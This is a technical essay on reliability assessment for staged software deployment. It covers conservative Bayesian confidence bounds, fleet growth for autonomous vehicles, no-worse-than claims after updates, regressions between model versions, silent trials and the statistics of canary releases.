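Aviation faced the same problem decades earlier. Airliner rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flown for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether anybody could show that software meets such a requirement.

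In one analysis, an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches the software run for t hours without failing. Under that analysis's assumptions, the chance that the software will run for at least another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). The observer can therefore give only even odds that it will run for another t hours. To give even odds on another billion hours without failure, the observer would have to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

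An observer who already has a favourable opinion of the software needs less testing, but most of their final confidence has to come from that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how confident an observer would have to be beforehand to give the software even odds of running for a million hours without failure, after a test of 1,000 failure-free hours. In their example, the observer had to start out believing that the chance was 46 percent, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

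Finding and fixing faults during a rollout also has limits, because frequent faults show up first and rare ones take longer and longer to find. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the total running time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time between failures. At the 130th failure, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. Any one stage of a rollout is likely to miss nearly all such faults, even though together they may matter.

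Engineers often make bridges and engines highly reliable through a series of small improvements, leaving each one in service long enough to build up a record. Littlewood and Strigini thought this worked less well for software because a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity. Engineers can trust a fix only after running the fixed software for a long time.

### The confidence horizon

A company deciding whether to add ten vehicles next month needs to know how likely a mishap is in the near future, not the lifetime accident rate. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) based a method for staged deployment on this narrower question. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation for which a company can have the required confidence that no mishap will occur.

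Their method uses Bayesian inference. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely different failure rates are, and updates it as evidence comes in. The prior is difficult to choose. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. An assessor of critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

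Conservative Bayesian inference requires less from the assessor, who states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The assessor then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*).

In the simplest version, the assessor supplies a single number, P, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If P is 0.92, there is an 8 percent chance that the system has such a fault, and the assessor says nothing about how often it would cause trouble. The calculation then goes as follows:

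1. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would have got through the past operation without a mishap. The system as a whole had a probability of P + (1 − P)x of producing the clean record.
2. Suppose the company plans k times as much operation as it has already completed. A faulty system would get through both the past and the planned operation with probability xᵏ⁺¹, so the system as a whole has a probability of P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹ of getting through both.
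3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the confidence in no future mishap, now that the past has gone well.
4. Nobody knows x, so the assessor takes the value between 0 and 1 that makes the result as low as possible.

In one line:

Worst-case confidence = minimum over x in [0, 1] of (P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The most pessimistic case is an intermediate value of x, where the fault could easily have stayed hidden so far but will probably appear soon. A fault with x close to 0 causes mishaps so often that a clean record nearly rules it out, while one with x close to 1 causes them so rarely that it will probably cause no trouble in the planned period either. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the assessor can treat a faulty system as having one fixed failure rate, because spreading the belief over several rates never gives a more pessimistic answer.

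If P = 0.92 and k = 5, confidence is lowest at about x = 0.69, where x⁶ is about 0.108. The numerator is then 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.108 = 0.9286 and the denominator is 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69 = 0.9752, so the worst-case confidence is 95.2 percent. A company that has completed 1,000 hours without a mishap could therefore be 95 percent confident of completing another 5,000 without one. The worst case is a fault that would cause a mishap about once in 2,700 hours.

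A prior chosen simply because it looks pessimistic can make an assessor confident far too quickly. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of assuming that, if the system is faulty, every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A faulty system would then fail half the time on average, so a few successes make a fault look very unlikely.

This table from Bishop and colleagues gives the value of P that an assessor needs for each required confidence:

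| Planned operation as a multiple of past operation (k) | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The results depend heavily on P. For 95 percent confidence, lowering P from 0.92 to 0.82 shortens the horizon from five times the length of the past operation to just that length. With P = 0.92, the assessor was already 92 percent confident, before the system ran, that it would never cause a mishap. The clean record raises this confidence to 95 percent for a limited period. For a period 100 times as long as the record, the confidence comes almost entirely from the prior.

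The method is only as good as the evidence for P. That evidence has to come from how developers built and checked the system, and from how similar products turned out. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that this evidence is not widely available, though some companies may have enough in their own records.

### Growing the fleet

The horizon is an amount of operation, such as 600 vehicle-months, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. With a fleet of constant size and k = 5, two months without a mishap support another ten months of operation.

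If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of the time since production began, ignoring a small pilot fleet. After t months, the company can continue until total operation is k + 1 times its current level, which happens at month √(k + 1) × t. The horizon is therefore (√(k + 1) − 1) × t. For k = 5, this is 1.45 times the elapsed time, compared with 5 times for a constant fleet. The horizon doesn't depend on the production rate, as long as that rate is constant.

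A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon. After five years of steady production, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the company then doubles production, the horizon drops to 5.8 years. If it quadruples production instead, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes about three years to recover.

Bishop and colleagues give the example of an industrial vehicle for a restricted site such as a mine. The company runs five vehicles for 24 months without a mishap. With k = 5, those 120 vehicle-months support another 600, which would take five vehicles ten years to complete. If the company instead starts adding 10 vehicles a month, the fleet will complete them in 10 months.

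The company can reduce the drop by adding only 3 vehicles a month for the first year and 10 a month after that. The horizon then never falls below 15.4 months, but the company has only 41 vehicles at the end of the first year, compared with 125 under the faster plan. The horizon matters because a company needs time to notice a problem, decide what to do and slow down production.

For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues do not assume that there is a good chance of no fault at all. They assume 80 percent confidence that the car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, which for a short period is almost the same thing. If the developer wants 90 percent confidence at each step, the table gives k = 3. The expansion then runs as follows:

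- **First month:** one car drives 10,000 kilometres without a mishap. This supports three car-months.
- **Second month:** three cars drive. The record is now four car-months, which supports twelve.
- **Third month:** nine cars drive. The record is now 13 car-months, which supports 39, enough for the nine cars to continue for another 4.3 months.

The paper says that the second month carries a probability of mishap of "at most 90%", but this is a misprint for 10 percent.

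In the example, the developer has no driving record during the first month, so the worst-case confidence is only the initial 80 percent, below the 90 percent the developer wanted. A safety driver could make up for the shortfall. After three months the cars have driven 130,000 kilometres, but by the rule of three, that record alone shows only that they have fewer than one accident per 43,000 kilometres. Nearly all the confidence in the much lower rate comes from the simulations, track tests and other checks done before the first trip.

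### Risk at the start

Those checks can be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, ask what this means for the first people to use a new system. Suppose regulators are 99 percent confident that a new aircraft has at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight. If they are wrong, the chance could be as high as one in a thousand. The risk on the next flight is then at most:

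0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is one in 100,000, about 10,000 times the risk in the official claim. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the manufacturer would gain almost nothing by proving a lower failure rate with the same 99 percent confidence. To reduce the early risk, it has to make the claim less likely to be wrong, or limit how bad things could be if it is. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where a safety claim proved badly wrong.

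Safe operation lowers this bound slowly. In another example, assessors are 80 percent confident that the chance of an accident per mission is at most one in 100,000. They need 1,000 missions without an accident before they can put the risk at one in 10,000, which is still ten times the original figure.

*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) suggests adding a backup claim, a weaker limit that would still hold if the main claim failed. In its hypothetical example, 90 percent of newly certified airliner types have an accident risk of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10 percent have a risk of 10⁻². A passenger on a new type would then face a risk of up to about 10⁻³. If the manufacturer could show that even a bad type had a risk of at most 10⁻⁴, the passenger's risk would drop to about 10⁻⁵. Backup claims help most at the start and make little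 difference after enough safe operation.

A small first stage limits the number of flights made while the safety claim is most likely to be wrong, which is a strong argument for starting small, even though it does not make any single flight safer. If the risk is at most 10⁻⁵ per flight, the first 1,000 flights carry at most a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe.

### Limits of the method

The clearest limit is that a single mishap caused by the system reduces P, the probability that the system has no relevant fault, to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because engineers normally respond to such a failure by withdrawing the product and finding the fault, after which they have a new product and need a new argument.

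That makes sense for a few vehicles in a mine, but less so for a large fleet of cars. Even a car that meets its safety target will eventually have an accident. If the target is one accident in 100 million kilometres, a car that exactly meets it has a 10 percent chance of an accident in the first 10 million. An accident at that point could be bad luck or a sign that the car is much worse than its developers thought, and Bishop and colleagues say that their method cannot yet distinguish the two. Ordinary statistics can settle the question much later, after many accidents. Salako and Zhao show that other forms of conservative Bayesian inference can handle failures, but that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed.

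Fair sampling is also hard at a small scale. Past operation supports a prediction only if it has the same mix of conditions as future operation. In the 1–3–9 example, the first car would have to meet the same mix of roads and weather as the nine that follow it. But summer driving is weak evidence about winter, and one test car cannot visit every region where the full fleet will drive. The assumption of matching conditions is therefore weakest in the early stages, when the company most needs the method.

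Bishop and colleagues also concede that nobody can plausibly claim that a complex driving system that relies on machine learning has a good chance of being free of faults. They are more hopeful about simple safety monitors, such as one that brakes when a laser scanner detects an obstacle ahead. On a restricted site, engineers might be able to check such a monitor thoroughly enough to support that claim. In city traffic, dangerous situations are too varied for a simple rule to recognise, and a car that brakes at every possible hazard would be of little use.

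For complex systems, the assessor can claim that the failure rate is no higher than some very low limit, rather than zero, as in the example with the nine cars. The worst-case calculation then assumes that the system's failure rate is exactly that limit. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trips, the calculation never gives a lower rate, even after a billion trips without a failure. To get a lower rate, developers have to justify a lower limit with other evidence, such as more simulation. Bishop and colleagues leave open how far this approach could support a growing fleet.

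The calculations above also treat mishaps as independent events. Salako and Zhao doubt this for self-driving cars, because a sudden change in conditions can cause a run of mistakes. A long clean record may then only mean that the car has not yet met those conditions. They found that if assessors allow for such dependence and start with too little confidence, testing is futile, because a growing record of success eventually lowers their confidence that the system is reliable enough. In some cases, a record with no failures supports less confidence than a record with a few.

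Finally, Bishop and colleagues assume that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, so for a car with frequent software updates, the calculation applies only between one update and the next.

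## What earlier safe operation is worth after an update

Suppose a company's driverless cars cover 2 million miles a week, and each new software version spends its first week on 5 percent of the cars. The canary drives 100,000 miles in that week. At that pace, it would need 100 weeks to reach the 10 million miles required for a good chance of noticing a doubled mishap rate. If the company releases a version every four weeks, 25 versions will have come out by then. Even with the whole fleet running it, a version drives only about 8 million miles before the next one replaces it.

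The company may have a clean record of many millions of miles on earlier versions. But according to *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021), a paper from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, earlier miles, real or simulated, may no longer indicate how safe a car is after an update to its software or decision model.

### Discarding the record or reusing all of it

The strictest policy is to count safe operation from zero for every new version, which is close to what IEC 61508 requires. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, object that this wastes useful information. A small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does, so the earlier record is still relevant, though slightly less so.

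The opposite policy, which California uses for its permits, is to add up the miles from all versions as if one unchanging car had driven them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer one possible defence in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. If a simple safety system outside the learned software prevents most accidents, the car's overall accident rate may hardly change when the learned part does. They accept this argument only as a first approximation, because an update also changes which errors the safety system must handle.

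A no-worse-than claim is a compromise between the two. The assessor states a confidence, say 90 percent, that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. Regulators already reason this way informally. The FDA clears many devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French law requires a changed railway system to be at least as safe as before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) puts such claims into mathematical form, which apparently nobody had done before.

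Their model can be drawn as a square chart, with the old version's failure rate along the bottom and the new version's up the side. Each point is a possible pair of rates, and the new version is no worse at points on or below the diagonal. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse places 90 percent of their belief in that half of the square, but doesn't specify how it is distributed there. Conservative Bayesian inference then finds the distribution consistent with this claim that is least favourable to the new version.

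Littlewood and colleagues had in mind replacements for systems such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 11 percent, because the assessor has set no limit on how bad it could be if either belief is wrong. Ten tests without a failure reduce this probability to 0.5 percent, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1 percent. More tests can never bring it below the 1 in 1,000 limit claimed for the old system.

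### Why the old system's odds are a poor starting point

Littlewood and colleagues proved that reusing the old version's odds as the starting point for the new version is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse.

For example, suppose the old system was equally likely to fail once in 10 demands or once in 10,000. If the same is true of the new system, 100 tests without a failure practically rule out the higher rate, and the expected failure probability drops to about 1 in 10,000. But the update may have improved the higher rate from one failure in 10 to one in 100. A system that fails once in 100 demands still has a 37 percent chance of passing all 100 tests, so passing them no longer rules out that rate. The expected failure probability after the tests is then about 1 in 360, because the update removed the faults that testing would have exposed but left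 a system that could still pass.

### The price of doubt in miles

Zhao and colleagues extended the model to include clean records for both versions. In their example, the developers are 90 percent confident, before road testing, that the first version's fatality rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. That version then has to drive 69 million miles without a death before they can be 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as a human. They then release an update.

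Let φ be their confidence that the update is no worse, θ their initial confidence that the old version met its goal, ε that goal, and p the human fatality rate. The old version has driven n₁ miles without a death and the new one n₂. Leaving out a factor very close to 1, the result is:

Worst-case confidence = A / (A + B + C)

- A = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(n₁ + n₂), for the case where both versions meet the goal
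- B = (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(n₁ + n₂), for the case where both are just too dangerous
- C = (1 − φ) × (1 − p)^(n₂), for the case where the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just too dangerous

Clean miles on either version reduce B, but only clean miles on the new version reduce C, the doubt about the update itself, no matter how long the old version's record is.

In the table, Zhao and colleagues give the new miles for 100, 99 and 80 percent. The other figures follow from their formula.

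| Confidence that the update is no worse | Confidence in the required safety just after the update | New miles without a death to get back to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | None |
| 99% | 94% | 19 million |
| 90% | 84% | About 120 million |
| 80% | 74% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1 percent therefore requires 19 million miles of driving, which would take the canary in the opening example 190 weeks. The whole fleet would need almost ten weeks, and by then two more versions would be out.

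In the 80 percent row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did with no earlier record. This is because the assessment of the old version started with 90 percent confidence that the system was 100 times safer than a human, while the assessment of the new one starts with only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. If the developers have equally good evidence about the new version's design, they may do better to assess it from scratch. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the results of both approaches, but warn that discarding knowledge may be unwise.

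A very long clean record can reduce confidence in the update. If developers are 99 percent confident that the update is no worse than the old version, about 93 million clean miles on the old version are enough to release the update without any test miles. Beyond about 14 billion clean miles, they need test miles on the update again. A car that exactly met the safety goal would probably have had a fatal accident by then, so the record suggests that the old version was better than the goal. The developers' stated beliefs don't rule out an exceptionally good old version followed by an update that fails to meet the goal.

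Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience gives little reason to believe that last possibility. They answer that assessors should then state the knowledge that excludes it. The wording of the claim also matters. If an assessor is 95 percent sure that an update is no worse, all of the remaining doubt might apply to cases where the old version was excellent. Being 95 percent sure however good the old version was is a stronger claim, and in their main comparison it supported more confidence from the same data. Even with this stronger claim, confidence was highest when the old record was about 500 million failure-free runs, and a longer record lowered it. They also warn assessors against choosing whichever wording gives the most favourable result.

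Later papers have tried to make more use of operating data from before a change. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extends the results for vehicles that developers keep improving. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) also assumes some initial confidence that the system has no faults, which lets earlier operation strengthen a reliability claim when there is little data from after the change.

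### A worked example from August 2026

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method on a smaller scale. A car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The assessor wants to be confident that it fails in at most one in 1,000 traffic scenarios. The inputs are:

- **Prior confidence:** 80 percent, for each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios.
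- **No-worse-than claim:** 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. This rests on adverse conditions, which make up 9 percent of summer scenarios and 14 percent of winter ones.
- **New evidence:** 200 summer scenarios without a failure.

A record of 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises the worst-case confidence to only 0.899, from 0.844 with no winter record. Those 1,000 scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly eight old scenarios for each new one. The benefit levels off, and no amount of winter driving can raise the confidence above a limit set by the other inputs.

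The published figures look slightly too favourable. An assessor with no winter record could believe there is an 80 percent chance that the summer failure probability is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20 percent chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000. Those beliefs fit all the stated inputs, but after 200 clean scenarios they give a confidence of 0.827, below the supposed minimum of 0.844. This discrepancy does not affect the general pattern of a modest gain that levels off.

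The example changes the setting and keeps the car's software fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The mathematics should carry over, since Littlewood and colleagues point out that one system in two settings and two systems in one setting lead to the same equations. The 90 percent is much harder to carry over, because an assessor can count wet roads and dark evenings but has no comparable count for what retraining did to a network. Even claims about settings can be wrong. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding.

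### What the records leave out

The calculations so far assume that nothing has failed. In another study from August, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) showed that once something has failed, the level of detail in the records makes a large difference. They consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Some assessors have logs that distinguish the two, while others know only the number of failures.

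If there are no failures, both groups need the same amount of evidence. In the main example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor with the detailed log needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence. An assessor with only the simple count would conclude that about a thousandth of that is enough. The reliability targets are only illustrative, and these are far more decisions than any canary release could observe, but the example shows that missing detail can make a cautious calculation far too optimistic.

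In one version of the example, no amount of further success restores the lost confidence, because the assessor has allowed for the possibility that a good monitor practically never makes one of the two types of error. If that error then occurs, the worst-case interpretation is that the monitor isn't good. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that even good monitors occasionally make each type of error. An assessor who doesn't know which errors occurred can still get a safe answer by calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest.

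Better logs help only if somebody can establish what the right decision was. When a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and engineers have to simulate the drive without the braking to find out. Salako and Muhammad also restrict their results to the time between significant updates, and they count further training and a changed decision threshold as significant.

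Developers who repair a fault often restart testing from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) builds on a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that restarting is more lenient than keeping the failure on record. In one example, software must handle 4,602 demands without a failure to support 99 percent confidence that it will also handle the next 46. If it fails once and the developers restart, they need another 4,602. If they keep the failure on record and assume that the repair changed nothing, they need 9,229 demands in total. The failure must have come within the first 4,602, so at least 4,627 remain.

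### Can anybody justify the claim for a retrained network?

All of these methods take as an input the confidence that the updated system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified this confidence in practice, and they chose the values in their own examples arbitrarily.

The argument from earlier safe operation is most convincing when engineers leave a system as it is and add an independent safety monitor. Salako and colleagues explain that the new system should then fail dangerously only where the old one would have failed too. Some doubt remains because an added part occasionally causes new problems. Like Bishop and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues see a simple monitor as a good basis for confidence in a car that otherwise relies on machine learning.

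Retraining a network behind an existing monitor can cause more mishaps even if the network makes fewer errors. Suppose the old network makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and the monitor catches 99 of them, which leaves one mishap. The retrained network makes only 50, but some are of a new kind, and the monitor catches 48, which leaves two mishaps. Littlewood and colleagues make the more general point that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable.

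Simulation can test the network and monitor together. Before release, a company can run the old and new versions through the same million scenarios and examine every case where the new one does worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest this kind of accelerated testing, along with libraries of regression tests and safety constraints on the training itself. These are probably the best evidence available for a retrained network, and they can expose large regressions much faster than road driving. But the tests cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include, and they depend on how the simulator models things like rain and pedestrians. Developers can make the tests stricter by including more of the situations that cause trouble, but only if they know which situations those are, and retraining may change them.

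A company could also use its own release history. Salako and colleagues recommend basing the confidence on how often similar changes have made things worse. By the rule of three, 300 updates in a row with no deterioration would support 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of updates are harmful. At one update every four weeks, that would take 23 years. The company would also have to know that none of the 300 had raised the mishap rate, which it cannot do if each version drove only a few million miles.

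Long-term improvement is not enough either, because the failure rate can fall over several years even though some updates raise it. Statistical models can predict future failures from past ones, and Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's records of disengagements, in which control passes from the software to a human driver. In later work, they consider the forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe enough. A forecast made just after a harmful update will not reflect the change until the next failure. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues argue only that programmers succeed more often than they make things worse, and suggest 50 percent as a cautious figure. In the fatality example, using that figure would cut confidence from 95 percent to 42 percent on the day of the update. Retraining can also cause regressions, which experiments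 have measured.

Doubts also add up over successive updates. Even if the company is 99 percent sure that each update is no worse than the version before it, after 25 updates it may be only 75 percent sure that none of them made the car less safe. It can stop the doubts from adding up by keeping one version in service long enough to build its own record, but this delays improvements.

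## Experiments that compare an old version with a new one

Developers who still have the old version of a model can measure regressions directly by running both versions on the same test cases and counting those that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues called these cases "negative flips" and counted them on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

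They found that retraining alone can cause regressions. Two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting values, both scored 78.3 percent but differed on 10.4 percent of the test images. If those differences were split evenly between improvements and regressions, replacing one copy with the other would cause regressions on about 5 percent of the images and leave the average score unchanged.

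A more accurate network can also introduce new errors. When Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.24 to 25.85 percent, but 4.89 percent of the images were regressions. On 50,000 test images, the new network fixed about 4,640 errors and introduced about 2,445.

An older technique, backward-compatible training, lets an image search service adopt a new network without reprocessing its whole collection. The service stores a numerical description of every picture, and the technique trains the new network to produce descriptions comparable with the stored ones. But it does little to preserve correct answers. In Yan and colleagues' test, in which both versions were ResNet-18, it reduced regressions only from 6.44 to 6.39 percent. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines a related case, in which a company replaces the search component that finds documents for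 a language model with one that other developers trained independently.

### Regressions in language models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of small, freely available language models. One comparison used 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects. Qwen 3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5. The published figures imply the following counts, with those for the new model accurate to within a question or two:

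| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 880 | 365 | 1,245 |
| **Old model wrong** | 428 | 1,327 | 1,755 |
| **Total** | 1,308 | 1,692 | 3,000 |

The gain of 63 correct answers is the difference between 428 improvements and 365 regressions. How serious the regressions look depends on the denominator. They are 12 percent of all questions but 29 percent of those the old model answered correctly. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) suggests a third measure, the share of the new model's errors that are regressions, which here is 22 percent.

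The rate varies greatly between tests and models:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Share of earlier correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | School mathematics | +4.8 points | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Competition mathematics | +23.6 points | 20.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Programming | +18.3 points | 25.4% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 points | 55.2% |

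All these models came out between 2023 and 2025 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to today's much stronger models. Some of the answers that the old model got right and the new one got wrong were probably lucky guesses. On multiple-choice questions, regressions were concentrated where the old model was unsure. In programming this pattern was weak or absent, so developers can't find the regressions just by rechecking the cases where the old model was unsure.

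Language models also vary from one run to the next, so some apparent regressions are only noise. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each model the same 2,000 questions ten times. Qwen 3 was reliably better than Qwen 2.5 on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. On the typical changed question, the share of correct answers moved by 90 percentage points. For an update from Llama 3 to 3.1, the paper gives inconsistent counts of changed questions (426 and 591), but both include many changes in each direction. A single run of each Llama version missed 42 percent of the reliable changes found by the repeated runs, and a quarter of the changes it did show were noise.

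The losses also varied by subject. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, while Llama 3.1 got worse in physics. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average score could have got a worse model for its work.

Regressions are harder to count for cars and robots than for image classifiers, because a photograph has one correct label but there are many acceptable ways to drive through a junction. Developers have to run both versions through the same simulated scenarios and compare how each run ends. Chance can easily mislead them. Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup in 80 percent of attempts, and engineers run the same software twice through 1,000 scenarios. In about 160 of them, the first run will succeed and the second will fail, although the software hasn't changed. Repeating each scenario several times, as in Cacioli's study, would separate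 these chance differences from real regressions.

### What it costs to prevent regressions

The simplest remedy is to train the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, penalizes the new model whenever its output differs from the old model's. In their main setting, the penalty was six times as large for training images that the old model had classified correctly.

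In the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, this reduced regressions from 4.89 to 2.90 percent of images but raised the new network's error rate by almost half a percentage point. On 50,000 images, that is about 1,000 fewer regressions and 235 more errors overall. A hospital whose doctors have learned where the old version fails might accept the extra errors to get fewer regressions, while a photo app might prefer the lower error rate.

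Averaging the outputs of several networks reduces errors and regressions, but every network has to process every image, and the old version must also have been a group of networks. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses updates that add new categories, which can crowd the old ones and make them easier to confuse. The method gives the new categories an artificial advantage only during training, so that the network has to learn the old ones more firmly. Developers must also train an extra reference model.

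| Remedy | Update | Regressions, without and with the remedy | Overall error, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Larger network | 4.89% → 2.90% | 25.85% → 26.32% |
| Average of 16 networks | Larger networks | 4.89% → 1.64% | 25.85% → 22.20% |
| Margin-preserving training | Larger network, twice as many categories | 6.14% → 3.79% | 26.38% → 24.95% |
| Margin-preserving training | Same network, twice as many categories | 9.15% → 6.02% | 32.88% → 34.12% |

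In the last case, another variant of the method reduced regressions to 6.09 percent without raising the error rate, so at least some updates can avoid the loss of accuracy. But none of these methods came close to eliminating regressions.

Other researchers have tried to reduce regressions by making the new model more compatible with the old one. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) notes that retraining on the old and new data together still produces many regressions, and proposes blending the parameters of the two models. For language models, Cacioli cites work in which adding a component trained for compatibility with the old version cut regressions by up to 40 percent.

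A company can also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10 percent of requests. When they tested Gemma on programming, redirecting requests fixed 29 percent of the regressions and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. When they tested Qwen on mathematics, it fixed 27 percent of the regressions but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old model got some of the redirected requests wrong. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a real deployment would probably do worse.

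Choosing which requests to redirect is difficult because the company doesn't know which answers the old model would get right. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 (0.5 is guessing) at separating regressions from answers that stayed correct. When the researchers included questions that the old model had got wrong, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

### Shadow running and silent trials

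Shadow running has an advantage over a canary release because both versions process the same cases. In a canary release, each patient or trip gets only one version, so engineers can compare averages but can't tell which cases the other version would have handled better.

Hospitals use shadow running in silent trials, in which a model receives the records of current patients and stores its predictions without showing them to clinicians. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants have a blocked kidney. On a scale where 0.50 is no better than guessing, the model scored 0.90 at separating blocked from unblocked kidneys during development, but 0.50 in the silent trial.

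The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed since they collected the original data. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. The trial caught a complete failure before it could affect patient care, which is strong evidence for running such trials. However, the model was new, so the researchers had no earlier version to compare it with.

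When a hospital has an earlier version to compare with the new one, it can concentrate on the patients for whom the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 2,000 patients, and the new version is right for 40 of them. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The hospital would still want to examine the other 20 patients, because those are the regressions.

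A silent trial can't show whether doctors would have acted on the predictions or whether acting on them would have helped. It reveals even less about a system that acts by itself. Suppose a new driving version would steer one degree too far to the left. After 100 metres the car would be 1.7 metres out of position. In shadow running, the old version keeps the car in its lane, so the log shows only a series of one-degree disagreements. Codevilla and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem with recorded driving data: two models that predicted a human driver's actions equally well could differ dramatically in how well they drove a simulated car. Developers therefore need a simulator or a limited live trial to learn how a driving model responds to its own mistakes.

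### What spoils a live comparison

Engineers want to check a canary often and stop it as soon as the results look bad, but an ordinary statistical test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has that rate only if they check once. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 percent, and with ten it is about 19 percent.

Repeated attempts can also let a bad version through. If each canary run has a 40 percent chance of catching the problem, a team that tries three times has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one pass.

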